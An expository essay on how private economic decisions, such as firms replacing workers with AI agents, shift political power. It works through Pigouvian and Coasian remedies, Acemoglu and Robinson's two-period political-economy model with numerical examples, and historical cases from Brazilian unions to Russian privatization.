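# How private economic decisions change who holds political power, and what this implies for delegation to AI

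## Externalities, political power and how they meet

Political economists have often observed that private business decisions can affect political influence as well as prices. A merger, an investment or the replacement of staff by software can change which groups influence a legislature, and so change the laws that bind people who never dealt with the firm. Much of the modern theory comes from Luigi Zingales, and from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who write together on democracy and institutions.

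Suppose an insurance company dismisses 400 of its 600 claims handlers and rents AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, from one of a few large providers. The ordinary effects are that the company's costs fall, premiums may fall with them, the dismissed handlers' search for work pushes down pay for others in the trade, and the provider's revenue rises.

The same decision also shifts political influence. The 400 dismissed handlers paid union dues, and a strike by all 600 could have stopped the company from settling claims, which a strike by the remaining 200 probably could not do. The provider has more income to spend on lobbying, and it has gained a customer that would suffer if a regulator suspended the service. Premiums and wages do not reflect any of these effects. One insurer changes very little, and the dismissed handlers keep their votes, which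 they may well use in anger. If most large employers do the same within a few years, the combined effect could be considerable.

Part of this example already appears in the literature on AI. The preprint *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, links AI's need for computing power to a greater concentration of capital, and that concentration to a stronger interest among technology firms in regulatory capture, where a public authority comes to serve the industry it should regulate. Acemoglu also discusses whether AI will further concentrate wealth and power in an episode of the podcast Pitchfork Economics. The part about the union is an inference from older work on organised labour.

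### What counts as an externality

Economists usually analyze effects on bystanders as externalities, which are effects of one party's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. The textbook notes *Chapter 7: Externalities* define an externality more exactly as a case where one agent's welfare depends on real variables that other agents set without attending to that agent's welfare. Let B's welfare be U_B(b, a), where B chooses b and A chooses a. There is an externality if a change in a changes U_B and A gives that change no weight when choosing.

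The word "real" excludes effects that reach people through prices. Sanjay Reddy's *How much does the standard theory of externalities and public goods really say?*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, examines the definition in a standard graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, which also counts only direct effects. Price effects are left out because a price change mostly moves money from one party to another. When 400 extra handlers on the job market push down pay, rival insurers gain what their own handlers lose. That may be unfair, but in the textbook's sense nothing is wasted. Reddy thinks this distinction is strained, and he cites work by Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) showing that price effects do reduce total welfare when some markets are missing or some parties know more than others.

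Under the strict definition, the insurer's decision produces almost no externality, because nearly all of its effects on other people come through wages and premiums. The exception is its effect on political influence, which does not pass through prices to the people who end up living under a different law.

Economists have never agreed on how to define an externality. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, complained that rigorous definitions were hard to find even though the concept dominated welfare economics. Half a century later, Reddy complained that economists must choose between a definition so narrow that it misses real harms and one so broad ("any uncompensated interdependence") that merely caring about a neighbour's life would create an externality.

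### The standard remedies

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou proposed what is now called a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Suppose a paper mill earns about $100 from its first tonne of paper each month and $1 less from each further tonne, so that without a tax it makes 100 tonnes. Each tonne does $40 of damage to a fishery downstream. If the mill is taxed $40 a tonne, it stops at 60 tonnes, because another tonne would earn it less than the tax. The 40 tonnes it gives up had earned it roughly $800 and cost the fishery $1,600, so the two together are $800 better off, leaving aside the tax revenue, which is only a transfer. The newsletter Knowledge Problem points out in its account of Pigou that the best amount of waste in the river is not zero. The mill still makes 60 tonnes because they are worth more than the damage they do. The same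 reasoning supports subsidies for activities that benefit others, and an article from the Cato Institute recalls Pigou's example of private parks, which please passers-by who pay nothing.

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties might reach the same result without a tax. If the fishery has a legal right to clean water, the mill can buy permission for its first 60 tonnes, which earn it $4,200 and do $2,400 of damage, but not for the last 40, which earn it $800 and do $1,600 of damage. If the mill has the right to pollute instead, the fishery will pay it between $800 and $1,600 to give up those 40 tonnes. The mill produces 60 tonnes either way. The legal right only changes who pays whom, which matters a great deal to both parties. The result holds only if the right is clear, a court will enforce it and bargaining costs little, which is plausible with two parties but not with a mill and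 ten thousand bathers.

The bathers face a free-rider problem. Each gains from a cleaner river whether or not she contributes to the payment, so each has a reason to leave it to the rest, and the group pays too little or nothing. The problem varies in severity. In Econlib's example of pirated CDs, many listeners do not pay, but enough do, out of conscience or because copying is a nuisance, that musicians still record albums, though fewer than they otherwise would. Anyone who wants to organise a union, a petition or a campaign against a bill faces the same problem.

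### What the remedies take for granted

Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain both require the rules to stay fixed while the parties adjust to them. In the mill example, the tax costs the mill $3,200 a month, which is $2,400 in payments plus about $800 in lost profit on paper it no longer makes. Repeal would be worth up to $3,200 a month to the mill. The fishery would lose $1,600 from repeal, and taxpayers would lose $2,400 in revenue, though each would lose too little to notice. These losses exceed the mill's gain by about $800, which is why the tax was a good idea. But no single opponent of repeal has as much reason to lobby as the mill does, and the taxpayers will free-ride.

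This arithmetic describes a small firm trying to get rid of a small tax, and it doesn't depend on politics on any grander scale. Reddy argues more generally that firms actively produce externalities, for instance by lobbying to weaken the definition and enforcement of environmental protections. In his view, a theory that takes the harm as given leaves out what needs explaining.

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, finds the same gap in the theory of the firm. In the neoclassical picture, a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no more authority over anyone than a customer has over a shop. Later theorists of incomplete contracts recognized power within the firm, because no contract covers every contingency and it matters who has the right to decide when something unforeseen comes up. But they still assumed that somebody else sets and enforces the rules of the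 game. Zingales objects that large firms have considerable power to influence those rules.

The remedies also need an authority outside the problem to set the $40 tax, or rule on who owns the river, for the general good. *Economics versus Politics* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2013) describes three views that have let economists recommend such remedies without asking whether that authority exists. Some hold that politicians want efficient policy because it gets them re-elected. Others treat politics as noise, which does damage but in no particular direction. A third group accepts that politics matters but maintains that good economic policy always improves it. Acemoglu and Robinson reject all three, arguing that systematic forces sometimes cause good economic policy to have bad political consequences. They call their mechanisms "mainly illustrative", and they do not ask economists to stop correcting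 market failures.

Last, someone has to know the size of the harm. Knowledge Problem criticises Pigou for assuming this knowledge even for river pollution, and the insurer's case is far harder. To tax the political effect of dismissing 400 handlers, an official would need to know which bills the weaker union will fail to stop, how much those bills will harm other people, and how much of the union's weakness is due to this employer rather than the forty others that did the same. Each tonne of pollution at least did the same damage, whereas a union may lose members for years with little consequence and then be unable to call an effective strike.

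### Power on paper and power in practice

An employer's choice of software might affect the law by changing how much political power its workers have. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) distinguishes two sources of power. De jure power comes from law and institutions, and includes votes, offices and the right to sit on a committee. De facto power comes from money, organisation, threats or being needed, whatever the law says, and groups with more economic resources usually have more of it. The dismissed handlers keep their de jure power, since each still has one vote, but they lose de facto power because the company and the public no longer depend on them to turn up.

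De jure and de facto power can move in opposite directions. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power Elites and Institutions* models a country of landowners and workers that becomes a democracy. The workers gain votes, but the landowners can respond by spending more on de facto power, for example on lobbying, and may keep the labour rules they want. Each kind of power can also increase the other. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that groups with de facto power today try to change political institutions to gain more de jure power later.

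A political equilibrium is the set of policies that results once every group has used the power it has. It need not be fair or efficient, and it can change without an election or a new constitution if one group's resources change. Acemoglu and Robinson's clearest example is the trade union. A union that holds wages above the competitive level creates a distortion, and many economists would advise the government to curb it. But higher wages are one of the main reasons workers join. If the government curbs the wage gain, membership shrinks, which weakens an organisation that in many countries has founded and funded parties and offset the influence of employers. Measured by wages alone, the policy is an improvement, but whether the country is better off depends on how the stronger side then uses its advantage. Acemoglu and Robinson formalise this in a two-period model, where policy in the first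 period shifts the balance of power that determines policy in the second.

Acemoglu and Robinson's argument concerns governments, and applying it to private firms makes the problem harder in one respect. They ask advisers to take later politics into account, which a minister who weakens a union could in principle do. An insurer has no reason to, because its managers answer for costs and premiums. The political consequence of their decision is an externality that falls mostly on strangers.

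### The political externality

A political externality, then, is an effect that an economic choice has on others by changing who holds political power. The term is not standard in economics, and the leading writers on the subject mostly don't use it. Acemoglu and Robinson write about effects on the political equilibrium, and Zingales about influence over the rules of the game. *Political Power and Market Power* (2025), an article on lobbying after mergers by Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, refers to "another form of consumer harm". Some economists would extend the word "externality" to cover such cases. In *Social Externalities and Economic Analysis*, Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney propose using it for any influence on third parties that no economic, social or psychological mechanism brings into line with the social good.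 That definition easily covers shifts in political power, but it also covers a great deal else, which is the excessive breadth that Reddy warns about.

The phrase can also be confused with the reverse case, in which a political decision has economic side effects. Mark Pennington argues in *Externalities: Market Failure or Political Failure?* that government action is itself a negative externality, because politicians win elections by promising benefits to small groups and spreading the cost over everyone else. A tariff that raises the price of steel for every carmaker is an example. With the insurer, the cause is a purchase of software, and the harm, if there is any, comes through a change in law. The two cases can combine, since a firm that gains influence may use it to obtain such a tariff. Bystanders rarely prevent this, according to Randall Holcombe, an economist at Florida State University,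 because a few well-organised groups can easily bargain with one another over policy, while most people cannot take part. When power itself is for sale, even organised losers struggle to buy it back, because nobody can hold the new owner to the terms.

Economists could treat the political effects of private decisions as one more externality, though an unusually hard one to measure. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti lean toward this view when they say that mergers harm consumers through both prices and regulation, and that a study which omits the second harm underestimates the total, although they also describe a feedback loop between market and political power. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning points to a deeper problem. If a private decision helps determine who writes the tax schedule, it also changes the authority that was supposed to tax the harm. This leaves open whether the theory of externalities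 can cover the political effects of private choices, including delegation to AI, or whether they need a model in which the rules themselves can change.

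## A model in which today's choices set tomorrow's political power

Acemoglu and Robinson name economists behind each of the excuses for leaving politics out. Donald Wittman built models in which efficient policy helps a politician stay in office, as did Casey Mulligan and Kevin Tsui. The development economist Abhijit Banerjee attributed the ruinous policies of the Liberian dictator Samuel Doe to blundering, saying Doe did not understand what a president's job involved. If most bad policy is like Doe's, countries need better advice, and advisers need not worry that it will set off a systematic political reaction.

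Privatization takes control of firms away from politicians, but the new owners may use that control in politics too, as some did in Russia. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny left this out when they made the case for Russian privatization in 1995. They argued that politicians' influence over firms was the main source of waste, so selling the firms would both improve them and weaken the politicians. Acemoglu and Robinson quote them: "Privatization fosters depoliticization because it robs politicians of control over firms." Their argument is an example of the belief that good economic policy always improves politics, known by the slogan "good economics is good politics".

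Banerjee and Esther Duflo hold a milder version of this view. Project Syndicate's *The Poor Economics in Why Nations Fail* contrasts their book *Poor Economics* with Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. Banerjee and Duflo expect people to improve local institutions from below, with some help from outside experts. They criticize the "melancholy political economy" of *Why Nations Fail*, in which national institutions lock countries into success or failure. The article presents this contrast as a caricature and suggests that the disagreement may be partly for show.

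The slogan is sometimes true. Breaking up a cartel, for example, lowers prices and also removes the profits that paid the cartel's lobbyists. Acemoglu and Robinson object to the claim that it is always true, and they use their model to describe when an economic gain comes with a harmful political effect.

### Two periods and a link between them

In each of two periods, someone chooses an economic policy, x1 now and x2 later. Today's welfare, W1(x1), depends only on today's policy, and later welfare, W2(x2), only on the later one, because no debts or machines carry over. If politics did not carry over either, the adviser could raise x1 until one more unit added nothing to today's welfare, without considering the next period.

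Acemoglu and Robinson then add the political link. Today's policy strengthens some groups and weakens others, which produces a distribution of power in the second period, p2 = π(x1). They treat p2 as a single number and, when they turn to the question of whom a policy favours, let it rise as already dominant groups gain power. That distribution produces the later policy, x2 = ξ(p2). The Greek letters pi and xi are only names for functions. Whoever picks x1 therefore also influences x2, and the best x1 satisfies

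W1′(x1) + W2′(x2) · ξ′(p2) · π′(x1) = 0

A prime marks the effect of one small extra unit. W1′ is today's gain from a little more x1. π′ is how much that increase shifts power, ξ′ is how much the shift in power changes later policy, and W2′ is how much the policy change affects later welfare. An adviser who considers only W1′ will choose the wrong x1 unless the product of the other three factors is zero.

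Acemoglu and Robinson name two cases in which this political effect is zero. If π′ is zero, today's policy does not change the balance of power. If ξ′ is zero, the balance of power does not change later policy, perhaps because a treaty fixes that policy. The formula also implies a third case, which they do not list. If later policy is already at its best point, W2′ is zero, and a small change in that policy in either direction barely affects welfare.

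The excuses for ignoring politics can be restated as claims about this chain. If voters make every winner adopt efficient policy, ξ′ is zero. If policy blunders happen regardless of earlier choices, x1 again does not affect x2. "Good economics is good politics" means that the political term adds to the gain whenever a policy corrects a market failure.

Acemoglu and Robinson spend most of their article on why π′ might differ from zero. Rents, meaning income above what is needed to keep a person or resource in its present use, give people a reason to organise, and an organisation built to defend a rent can do other political work. A policy that removes the rent shrinks the organisation. Income matters even where no organisation changes, because richer groups can spend more on politics. A leader also has to satisfy certain interests to stay in office, and they call these requirements "political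 incentive compatibility constraints". A reform that takes away those supporters' benefits may bring down the government, or lead it to replace the old distortions with new ones.

### A numerical example

Suppose welfare today is W1 = −(x1 − 1)², which is highest when x1 = 1, and later welfare is W2 = −x2², which is highest when x2 = 0. Let x2 = p2 = 0.5·x1. These functions are invented, but x1 could stand for how easy the law makes it to replace staff, and x2 for how far later labour law favours employers.

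An adviser who ignores politics recommends x1 = 1. Today's welfare is then 0, the highest possible. Later policy is 0.5, later welfare is −0.25, and total welfare is −0.25.

An adviser who counts the political effect would set x1 below 1. A small cut from 1 barely lowers welfare today, because welfare is flat near its peak, but raises later welfare at a rate of 0.5 per unit. Each further cut lowers today's welfare more and raises later welfare less. The best choice is x1 = 0.8, where both rates are 0.4 per unit (W2′ is −0.8, ξ′ is 1 and π′ is 0.5). Total welfare is then −0.04 − 0.16 = −0.20. Compared with x1 = 1, welfare is 0.04 lower today and 0.09 higher later.

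The choice that accounts for the political side effect still goes four-fifths of the way to the textbook choice. In this example, an economist who discovers the side effect should scale back the reform but has no reason to drop it.

### Which choices deserve suspicion

The formula alone gives an adviser little guidance, since almost any policy might change politics somehow. Kelvin Lancaster and Richard Lipsey gave economists a similar warning in 1956 with their general theory of the second best, which showed that when an economy has several flaws, fixing one of them can make matters worse. The usual example is a monopolist that pollutes a river. Breaking up the monopoly raises output, and pollution rises with it. Farrell (2013) welcomed Acemoglu and Robinson's argument in *Economists and the theory of politics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, but a commenter replied that the pair seemed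 to have rediscovered Lancaster and Lipsey's theory.

Acemoglu and Robinson anticipated the comparison and answer that their problem comes from the effect of today's reform on future politics, while Lancaster and Lipsey's comes from interactions between several market failures. They also say they can identify which reforms are dangerous. If a higher x favours the groups that already dominate, later policy already leans too far their way, and favouring them today adds to their power, then raising today's policy, x1, above its present level tends to push later policy, x2, further from its best point. The politics of such reforms, and of reforms that weaken whoever was holding the dominant groups in check, most need study.

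The result depends heavily on the assumed existing lean. Let later policy be x2 = b + 0.5·x1, where b is the lean toward employers before x1 is chosen. With b = 0.5, the best x1 falls to 0.6, and the loss from ignoring politics rises from 0.05 to 0.20. With b = −0.5, later policy starts out leaning against employers, and x1 = 1 brings it exactly to its best point, so the naive adviser is right. With b = −1, the best x1 is 1.2, so an adviser should favour employers more than today's economics alone would justify.

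The commenter has a point about form, since the model is a second-best problem in which later politics is the flaw nobody can fix. The rule about direction adds content, but only through a further premise from Acemoglu and Robinson's wider work, that dominance by a narrow group harms everyone else. To apply the rule, an adviser has to know who is dominant, and employers and unions in the same industry will often each name the other.

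The rule also misses some of Acemoglu and Robinson's own cases. When a reform removes what held a ruling coalition together, it hurts the dominant group and risks a coup or a civil war. They warn separately about such reforms, which the algebra about direction does not cover.

In a comment on Farrell's post, the journalist Matthew Yglesias asked whether he should pretend that an inefficient arrangement is efficient because the unions that benefit from it also defend public pensions. The model gives him no reason to, since he can report W1′ and the political term separately and let readers add them. JW Mason replied that the usual advice, to organise production as efficiently as possible and share out the proceeds afterwards, requires that the two can be chosen separately. If the sharing depends on power, and power depends on how production is organised, they can't be. In the model's terms,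 compensation for the losers is part of x2, so whether a promise to pay them is kept depends on how much power they have later.

### When private firms make the choice

In this model, a policymaker who wants the best for everyone chooses x1 during what Acemoglu and Robinson call a "window of policy opportunity", when vested interests do not fully determine policy. The manager who decides whether to replace 400 claims handlers with software is in a different position. Acemoglu and Robinson do not analyze this case, but their model extends to it easily.

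Suppose 1,000 employers each choose how much work to hand to software, on a scale where 1 is the most profitable amount. Their average choice is x1, and each later bears the same loss, x2², where x2 is later policy. An employer that cuts back from 1 to 0.8 gives up 0.04 in profit. This lowers the average by 0.0002 and later policy by 0.0001, which reduces the employer's own later loss by about 0.0001. The employer therefore loses 400 times what it gains. If the employers choose independently, each picks about 0.99975 and ends up with a payoff of roughly −0.25.

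This is an ordinary externality, in which each employer counts only a thousandth of π′ and ignores the rest, which falls on others. A Pigouvian tax corrects it. With a tax of 0.4 per unit (exactly 0.3996, since each employer already counts its own thousandth), each employer stops at 0.8, where the gain from one more unit equals the tax. If the government returns the revenue, everyone ends up at −0.20. The harm passes through political power and then law, but the arithmetic is the same as for pollution in a river. This model alone therefore gives an economist no reason to treat political effects differently from other externalities. However, the tax has to be imposed by someone the employers do not already influence, and the model assumes there is one.

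Small employers ignore politics, but a dominant firm may consider it closely for its own benefit. If a single firm makes the choice and gains 0.4 for every unit by which later policy shifts in its favor, it chooses 1.1, more than the most profitable amount, because the extra political influence is worth more to it than the lost profit. Total welfare falls to −0.3125, lower than when nobody considered politics, and the tax needed to bring the firm back to 0.8 rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

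Other economists have modelled political leaders who consider their future power in this self-interested way. In *On the Faustian Dynamics of Policy and Political Power* (Bai and Lagunoff, 2009), one citizen leads in each period and chooses how much to invest for the public. The investment changes the economy, and the state of the economy determines which citizen leads next. Leaders care whether they stay in power, and who succeeds them, only because a successor would choose different policies. As a historical example, Bai and Lagunoff cite Lyndon Johnson, who reportedly said after signing the Civil Rights Act in 1964 that his party had lost the South for a generation.

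If more public investment gives power to people who want even more investment, a leader who foresees this invests less than he would if his power were permanent, to slow the shift. Bai and Lagunoff call this the "political preservation effect". A weaker opposing effect encourages investment, because investing today is more productive if successors will invest more. Power still shifts, but more slowly at first. The leader considers how policy affects power, as Acemoglu and Robinson recommend, but he judges the consequences by his own preferences, so the result may not be good for anyone else.

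Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, gives a harsher case, in which an elite blocks a technology that would enrich it. Suppose the elite earns 10 a year now. With the new technology it would earn 12 a year while it kept power and 6 a year after losing it, and it could lose power only right after the first year. It values income in any year at 0.9 times the same income a year earlier. Refusing the technology is worth 100. If the chance of losing power is one in two, accepting is worth 93, so the elite refuses. If the chance is one in five, accepting is worth about 109, so it accepts. If the elite were sure of keeping power, it could share the gains with everyone and still come out ahead.

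Acemoglu notes that patience makes this worse, because a patient elite puts more weight on the years after it has lost power. That is true only when the risk of losing power is high enough. With these numbers, if that risk is below one in three, the elite won't refuse, however patient it is. The same arithmetic is consistent with his conclusion that secure elites sometimes accept change more readily than frightened ones.

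The same link from choice to power can lead to opposite mistakes. A thousand small employers adopt too much because none of them considers the political effect, while an elite in these models that does consider it may adopt too little.

### How strong the link has to be

Acemoglu and Robinson give no formulas for W1, W2, π or ξ, and they leave much of the theory and evidence to future work. Bai and Lagunoff fill part of this gap by showing that majority voting can produce their rule for who leads next if richer citizens' votes weigh more. But in 2009 they remarked that economists knew less about how policy changes power than about how power changes policy. Acemoglu's lecture still takes the chance that the elite loses power as given.

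The missing number matters a great deal. Here k replaces the 0.5 in the first example, so that x2 = k·x1. The table gives the result for four values of k, and what happens at each value if an official sets the tax at 0.4 because they believe k is 0.5.

| Strength of the link (k) | Best x1 | Loss from ignoring politics | Change in welfare from a tax of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.32 |
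| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.004 | −0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | −0.036 |

Halving the link k from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the loss from ignoring politics by a factor of more than thirteen. The tax does good only if k is above one third, so an official who believes k is 0.5 when it is 0.25 leaves people worse off than one who ignores politics. Other functions would give other thresholds, but when the political effect is weak, the economists who ignored it were nearly right, and correcting for it without knowing its strength risks doing harm.

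The condition requires political power to respond smoothly, as Acemoglu and Robinson assume in a footnote, but power may instead change abruptly, as with the strike power of a shrinking union. Suppose power stays constant until x1 reaches 0.9 and then jumps, moving later policy from 0 to 0.5. At x1 = 1, a small change in x1 affects neither today's welfare nor the balance of power, so the condition holds. Yet total welfare is −0.25, whereas stopping just short of 0.9 would have left it near −0.01. Someone who measured only the effects of small changes around x1 = 1 would find no political externality. A ceiling on x1 would do more good than a tax equal to the harm of one more unit, if the threshold were known.

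Acemoglu and Robinson cite historical episodes as evidence that the link is strong in practice. Because they chose cases that illustrate the problem, the episodes can show that economic reforms sometimes shift power with serious results, but not how often this happens.

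## Historical cases offered for the model

Acemoglu and Robinson sort their cases by whether an economic change affected politics through rents, through incomes or by breaking up a ruling coalition. For two of the cases, American unions and Atlantic trade, there are also statistical tests that compare many counties or countries.

### Rents that pay for organisation

In the late 1970s, when a military dictatorship ruled Brazil, workers at the Scânia truck factory in São Bernardo went on strike for better pay and conditions. Luis Inácio Lula da Silva, the leader of the local metalworkers, helped organise them, and strikes spread across the country. A year later the Workers' Party grew out of the movement, and it later helped force the military from power. "In struggling for wages," Lula said afterwards, "the working class won a political victory." Acemoglu and Robinson point to similar roles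 for Solidarity in communist Poland and for the union federation that fought apartheid in South Africa.

In the United States, by contrast, unions lost power. Congress protected them in 1935 but restricted them in 1947, and union membership peaked as a share of the workforce in the early 1950s. From the 1970s, freer trade exposed employers to more competition, leaving unions less to bargain for, and the Reagan administration was hostile to them. Acemoglu and Robinson connect the decline to rising inequality and, more speculatively, to soaring pay for chief executives and the deregulation of finance. Some of the income unions lost went to shareholders, who include workers with retirement accounts. Truthout's *The Costs of “Good” Economics* points out that this does not replace the lost influence, because small investors have no comparable organisation and the executives of their mutual funds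 have different politics.

States with strong unions may elect Democrats for other reasons, and Democrats may then pass laws that help unions, so national trends can't show whether weaker unions change elections. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) avoids part of this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a right-to-work border. Right-to-work laws let employees in a unionised workplace stop paying the union that still bargains for them, which encourages free-riding. The paper covers about 200 counties in nearly 400 pairs over the ten presidential elections from 1980 to 2016. Seven states adopted a law in that period, and the estimate rests on how their border counties changed relative to their neighbours afterwards. Before the laws passed, the paired counties had similar populations and showed no sign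 of diverging politically.

After a law passed, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to the neighbouring county, and turnout fell by about 2 points. Unions' share of campaign contributions fell by about 1.25 points, and Democratic candidates did not make up the money elsewhere. Non-professional workers were less likely to report being contacted about voting. Fewer legislators came from working-class jobs, and state policy moved to the right, including on the minimum wage.

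This is the best evidence among the cases linking an economic rule to political power, though the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Four of the seven laws date from 2012 or later, so those states had held only one or two presidential elections under them by 2016. States that adopt right-to-work laws often adopt other pro-business laws too, as the economist Thomas Holmes warned when he first made this kind of border comparison. Feigenbaum and colleagues get the same result after allowing for voter ID laws and other common conservative bills, and they argue that any further anti-union laws should count in the estimate anyway. The fall in the Democratic vote is a shift in power, but it doesn't show whether later policy was worse for most people.

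Acemoglu and Robinson compare two mining booms to illustrate the same mechanism. When anyone may dig, each miner leaves less for the rest, and too many people mine. One textbook remedy is to give the whole deposit to a single producer who can plan ahead. The authorities in Victoria, Australia, opened the goldfields to everyone, while those in Sierra Leone gave the diamonds to one company.

After prospectors found gold in Victoria in 1851, the landowners who made up the colony's political elite feared losing their farm labour. They wanted to ban mining, or at least to lease the land to large enterprises. But the gold lay on Crown land, and the British government, wary of the local elite's growing power, let anyone dig for a fee of 30 shillings a month. Half the men in Victoria were soon on the goldfields, and 38 of Melbourne's 40 police constables resigned to join them. Miners owed the fee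 whether or not they found anything. In 1854 they formed the Ballarat Reform League to fight the fee, and they also demanded the vote for all men. Some took up arms behind a stockade at Eureka, which police stormed on 3 December. Thirty miners and five policemen died.

In the outcry that followed, the government replaced the monthly fee, which came to £18 a year, with a £1 yearly licence. Victoria's 1853 constitution let men with a yearly licence vote, so miners could now qualify for £1. In 1855 eight of them won seats on the colony's Legislative Council. The next year the Council adopted the secret ballot by 33 votes to 25. All eight miners voted for it, and without them the vote would have been tied.

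In Sierra Leone, the colonial government gave the Sierra Leone Selection Trust almost exclusive rights to the country's diamonds in 1935. This worked well economically, because the Trust recovered nearly all the stones in the ground it mined, far more than small diggers did, and brought the government more revenue. The Trust also had its own security force. When chiefs and other families the British had favoured gained control of the legislature in 1952, they kept the monopoly, taxed it more heavily and punished illegal diggers on its behalf. The minister in charge, Siaka Stevens, later ruled the country and looted it. The same narrow group founded the first political parties, and after independence in 1961 the country slid into one-party rule.

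The mining rules alone cannot explain what happened, because too much else differed between Victoria and Sierra Leone. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that other factors weighed against Sierra Leone. The secretary of the Ballarat Reform League had been a Chartist in Wales, part of the British working-class campaign for the vote. He arrived in a colony whose constitution soon tied the vote to a licence. Sierra Leone had possibly 75,000 illegal diggers by 1956, enough to overwhelm the security forces and push the Trust back to its two best areas, yet they did not found a democratic movement. Perhaps people whose work is illegal cannot easily form a reform league, in which case legal recognition mattered as much as the rents did.

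### Who gets the money

In seventeenth-century England, Parliament blocked many of the trading monopolies that kings tried to grant, so much of the profit from Atlantic trade went to independent merchants and privateers (owners of private warships licensed to attack enemy vessels) who opposed the king. In Spain, the Crown of Castile owned the colonial trade and ran it through a House of Trade in Seville, so the profits enriched the king.

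Britain's Atlantic profits were large enough to matter in a war. In the 2003 draft of *The Rise of Europe* (published 2005), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson estimate that these profits averaged perhaps £200,000 a year between 1601 and 1650. In 1640 Charles I had to recall Parliament because he needed about £250,000, at the same prices, to fight Scotland. The Earl of Warwick made at least £50,000 from privateering in a single year and used his fortune against the king in the Civil War. In 1688 merchants gave perhaps £800,000 to William of Orange, whose invasion removed James II.

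The published version, *The Rise of Europe* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005), scored the limits on rulers in 24 European countries from 1 (no regular limits) to 7 (a parliament or similar body had at least equal authority). The table gives the average scores, weighted by population. The Atlantic traders are Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain.

| Average limits on the ruler (1 to 7) | 1500 | 1600 | 1700 | 1800 |
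| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantic traders | 1.75 | 1.62 | 1.83 | 4.00 |
| Rest of Western Europe | 1.99 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Eastern Europe | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The timing of this gap is a problem for the theory, though the gap itself seems to fit. The traders' average barely moved for two centuries after the Atlantic routes opened, and most of the gap appeared after 1700, when England had already had its Civil War and the revolution of 1688. France was the most populous of the five and had a revolution in 1789, so it probably accounts for part of the jump. Acemoglu and colleagues class France with the countries where the crown largely controlled overseas trade, but say its commercial interests may have helped force change later.

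Their regressions are more informative than the averages because they compare each country with its own past and allow for changes common to all of Europe. Limits on rulers rose more in the trading countries, which had not been pulling ahead beforehand. Protestantism, wars, Roman heritage and latitude did not explain the difference. Countries already on the rise might have been the ones that chose to trade, so other regressions use the length of a country's Atlantic coastline relative to its area, which hardly depends on any ruler's choices. The results are much the same.

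Acemoglu and colleagues also predict that Atlantic trade helped most where kings were already somewhat constrained. To test this, they used the share of people living in towns as a stand-in for income, and estimated a coefficient of 0.021 on the product of trade and initial institutions. The Netherlands started with an institutions score of 3, which is 2 points higher than a trading country that started at 1. The logarithm of Atlantic trade rose by 3.74 between 1500 and 1800, so the urban share of the Netherlands should have grown by 0.021 × 2 × 3.74, or about 15.7 percentage points, more than the other country's. Acemoglu and colleagues report a similar pattern for limits on the ruler.

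The main weakness is that the result depends on so few countries. Only five were Atlantic traders, and the theory's successes are two of these, Britain and the Netherlands. Without Britain, the estimated effect of Atlantic trade on urban growth roughly halves. Institutions before 1800 also had to be scored for the study, mainly from a historical encyclopedia, although other scholars' scores gave similar results.

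Historians also offer other explanations of the English Civil War, including religion and an aristocratic attempt to recover lost power. Many merchants who held royal monopolies also turned against the king, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on new wealth from outside the court. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the institutions the winners set up as oligarchic, and the groups that gained from them included slave traders. The seven-point scale of limits on European kings does not measure what happened to enslaved people.

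The most recent case is financial deregulation in the United States. After the Great Depression, American law barred banks from operating across state lines and separated commercial banking from investment banking. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that much of this regulation made little economic sense and cite evidence that lifting some of the restrictions sped up growth. Fixed commissions on stock trades ended in 1975, and a cap on savings-account interest ended in 1980. In 1994 Congress relaxed the limits on interstate banking, and mergers created large nationwide banks.

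Between 1980 and 2005, financial companies' profits grew by 800 percent after inflation, while other companies' profits grew by 250 percent. The sector's political donations rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006, when the next largest donor, health care, gave $100 million. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real increase was about threefold. Financiers also moved in and out of senior government posts. Acemoglu and Robinson, following Simon Johnson and James Kwak, think the most important result may have been the lack of new rules, especially for the mortgage-based securities and credit default swaps (a form of insurance against default) that played a part in the crisis of 2007–2008.

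It is harder to show that the early reforms caused the later failure. Johnson and Kwak say the industry could already block new regulation around 1980, before most of the deregulation. Truthout describes the growth of finance as both a result and a cause of the shift in political power, and calls the political effects of policy "both difficult and contentious" to evaluate. Some of the trouble also arose outside the merged banks, including at AIG, an insurance company that was the best-known seller of credit default swaps. The donations show that the industry spent more on politics as it grew richer, but not which rules it would have failed to stop with less money.

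Russia's sale of its state companies is the most disputed case. In October 1992 the government issued every adult a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles, for a fee of 25 rubles. By the following January, 97 percent of Russians had claimed theirs. Voucher holders could bid for shares, but the law also let a company's workers and managers use the company's own funds to buy 51 percent of the voting shares at a discount. In 1995 the government took loans it never meant to repay from banks, against its stakes in twelve highly profitable companies, mostly in energy. The banks then sold the shares to themselves in auctions that ignored or disqualified outside bids. By 2005, 71 percent of medium and large companies in industry and communications had a single shareholder who owned half the stock.

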